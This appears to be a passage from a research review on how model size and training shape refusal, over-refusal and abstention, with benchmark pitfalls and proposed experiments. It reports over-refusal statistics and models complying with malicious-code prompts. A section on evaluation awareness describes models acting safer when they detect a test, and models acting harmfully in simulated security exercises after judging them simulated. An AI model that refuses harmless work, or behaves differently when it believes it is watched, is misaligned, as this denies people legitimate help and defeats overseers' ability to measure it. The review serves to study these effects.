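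*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a similar effect of training data in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Both small and large models over-refused more when their training replies explicitly stated a refusal. They over-refused least, with comparable safety, when the replies gave only the reasons for refusing.

Meta's results with Llama 3 were more favourable to larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data to become as safe as the 70-billion one, and larger models were better at balancing the risk of complying with harmful requests against the risk of refusing harmless ones. Unlike Si and colleagues, Meta included borderline prompts with helpful answers in its safety data, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, which could explain why the results differed. However, when prompts asked the models to run malicious code,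 the 405-billion-parameter model complied 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion one.

Meta's result also shows that "the same training" can mean two things. Researchers can train models of every size on the same examples, in which case the larger model may learn more from them and become stricter. Or they can adjust the examples until every model refuses the same share of harmful requests, then compare how many harmless requests each refuses. The second method better isolates how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models are no longer trained on the same examples.

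### Unanswerable questions at different sizes

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention in models that answer questions about a home from video, as a household robot might. Its benchmark paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that a robot should decline, such as what is on "the white cabinet" when the room has several. People recognised 91% of the unanswerable questions, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43%.

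Across model families, size was a poor predictor of abstention. Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters abstained on 27% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 22% for GPT-5 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the effect of size depended on the model version.

| Qwen3-VL size | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary version | Unanswerable questions declined, reasoning version |
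|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 24% | 26% |
| 4 billion | 28% | 27% |
| 8 billion | 34% | 27% |
| 32 billion | 31% | 22% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that abstention improves with size within a model family. That fits the ordinary versions up to 8 billion parameters, but the reasoning versions hardly changed up to that size and then got worse. The two versions behaved almost alike at 2 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the share of questions the model correctly declined was nearly 10 percentage points lower for the reasoning version than for the ordinary one.

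In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They tested abstention on AbstentionBench, using an F1 score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. From smallest to largest, the models scored 58.6, 61.7 and 60.8, while average accuracy in mathematics rose from 54% to 67%. When the prompt told the models when to abstain, the 14-billion-parameter model did worst of the three.

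Li and colleagues say abstention improves only weakly from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 32-billion-parameter model came from a different family, Olmo 3, and had no reinforcement learning, so only the three Qwen3 models make a fair comparison. Among those, training mattered more than size. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters added 2.2 points, whereas an extra training stage, in which the 14-billion-parameter model learned to compare good and bad reasoning, added 5.6.

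Results for questions about supplied documents are similarly mixed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered passages so that they contradicted themselves or left out a necessary fact, and asked models to decline to answer and give the right reason. The share of correct refusals rose from 5% to 19% between the 1-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, and tripled between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In Qwen 1.5, it stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion parameters. At every size of OLMo 2, the version with preference training refused correctly more often than the version with only fine-tuning on examples.

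### How size and training interact

Between 2 and 32 billion parameters, abstention rose by about 8 percentage points in the ordinary Qwen3-VL models and fell by about 4 in the reasoning ones. The average, a rise of 2 points, describes neither group. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of size depends on the training. If the direction of the effect depends on the training, there is no single answer to whether size makes models more cautious.

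In several of these experiments, training had a stronger effect on larger models, whatever behavior it taught. Larger models got better harmlessness scores with RLHF, and they became robust sooner when trained on examples of attacks. When the training data had 200 blunt refusals and no harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, they refused too much. This suggests that rewarding guessing would increase it more in a large model than in a small one.

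Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a smaller effect in the larger of two Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the abstention score by 2.6 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. The score fell by 14.9 points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but that model differs in family as well as size. So training does not always affect larger models more strongly. There is good evidence that size and training interact, but much weaker evidence about how they will interact for a new kind of training.

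### Tests that hide or invent a trend

A benchmark cannot show a difference between model sizes when every model gets nearly the best possible score. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model's rate of toxic output fell from 24.6% before post-training to 0.01% afterwards, and that chat models of every size scored effectively zero. Harder prompts might have shown a difference between them. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a different attack strength for each task, so that success rates were not all 0% or 100%.

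Over-refusal is also so rare in current models that a small test can miss large differences between them. If Opus 5 and Fable 5 were each given 1,000 harmless prompts and refused them at the rates Anthropic measured, there would be a 37% chance that neither model refused any, and the test would not show the ninefold difference between their rates.

Wrong labels can hide an improvement too. Li and colleagues attribute the flat trend they found partly to errors in AbstentionBench's labels. Suppose 10 of 100 questions marked unanswerable do have answers. A small model abstains on 50 of the 90 that are truly unanswerable and, because it knows little, on 8 of the other 10. A larger model abstains on 55 of the 90, correctly answers 9 of the other 10, and abstains on the last. The larger model is better on both groups, but its recorded recall is 56%, against the small model's 58%.

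Leaked test questions are likely to favour large models. Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in later models' training data, and larger models remember more of that data. In one of Meta's tests, Llama 3 8B reproduced passages from its training data word for word 0.26% of the time, and the 405-billion-parameter model did so 1.13% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues avoid leaked questions by having models generate new ones for each evaluation.

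The models that checked the generated questions often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one pair scored only 0.061. Muhamed and colleagues therefore kept only questions that every checker approved. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same attacks, agreement was 0.32 on the same kind of scale.

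Changes in wording can also mislead an automatic judge. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that Qwen3-8B apologized or expressed regret in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. A program that detects refusals by looking for apologies would count many more from the larger model, even if both models refused the same requests. The phrasing barely differed between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

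### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose two models attack an outside system 30% of the time when they detect no test, and never when they detect one. If the smaller model detects the test in 10% of test runs and the larger one in 60%, their measured attack rates will be 27% and 12%. The larger model will look much safer, although the two are equally dangerous in real use.

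The bias can also make models look less cautious than they are. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they might have held back on a real network.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability increases smoothly with size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It left out the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, possibly due to the benchmark appearing in their training data.

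*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen again and tested more sizes per family. Manek used 203 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separated the two kinds. How well it separated them was measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

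Asking the models directly gave a similar result for Gemma. The smallest version correctly identified tests and ordinary use 77% of the time, and the largest did no better than chance. Simple memorisation of the benchmark is an unlikely explanation, because Manek found that the models could not complete its questions from the opening words and that its text was less predictable to them than comparable text.

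Manek's results make it implausible that size has the same effect in every model, but they come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The signal shows only that a model contains information about being tested, which the model may not use. The security exercises, in which newer Claude models suspected tests more often, are more relevant to the strongest models. Researchers who compare releases should therefore report how often each model suspected a test, and compare behaviour in the runs where it did not.

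### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four explanations remain for a change in caution: better knowledge and recognition of danger, different training rewards, company policy, and pressure to finish tasks. More than one of them can account for the same change between two releases, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

Training models of several sizes with the same recipe would test knowledge and recognition. Most experiments so far measure either refusal or abstention, and none measures how often agents ask a person. A fuller experiment would train every model on the same borderline examples, then test them all on harmful requests, harmless look-alikes, unanswerable questions and agent tasks with missing information.

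A researcher could test how rewards affect caution by training copies of one model with different rewards. The study of image questions by Suresh and colleagues comes close, although it varied the training method and not the reward alone. Scores on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning about images, changed by about 2 points at most, even under the methods that raised abstention the most, and none of those changes was distinguishable from zero. Caution can therefore change a great deal with almost no change in capability.

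Pressure to finish tasks is one way rewards could affect caution, and it needs a more specific test. One copy of a model would be rewarded only for finishing, and another would also be rewarded for stopping with a good reason. If pressure to finish does affect caution, the two copies should behave alike on single requests and differ most on long tasks that have gone wrong.

The effect of company policy is easiest to see when a law changes for some users of a model but not others. For example, if refusals rose from 2% to 5% where the new law applied and from 2% to 3% elsewhere, the law would account for 2 points of the 3-point rise, and whatever else changed would account for the other point. This comparison was not possible for the export-control order of June 2026, because Anthropic suspended its models for everyone.

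| Explanation | Refusal | Abstention | Escalation | Experiment that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and recognition | Larger models refuse fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones | Larger models abstain less when they know the answer and more when a question has none | Larger models ask less about routine steps and more before serious ones | One recipe across several sizes |
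| Training rewards | Refusals change when the rewards change, even at the same size | Models abstain more if wrong answers lose points | Agents ask more if useful questions earn credit | One set of weights with different rewards |
| Company policy | The product blocks more on restricted subjects, while the model may not change | Little change | More approvals for restricted actions, little change elsewhere | The same model before and after a legal change, for users the law covers and users it does not |
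| Pressure to finish tasks | Little change on single requests, more harmful actions late in long tasks | Models invent missing information to complete the task | Agents stop and ask less, especially when they are stuck | One set of weights, rewarded either for finishing only or also for stopping with a good reason |
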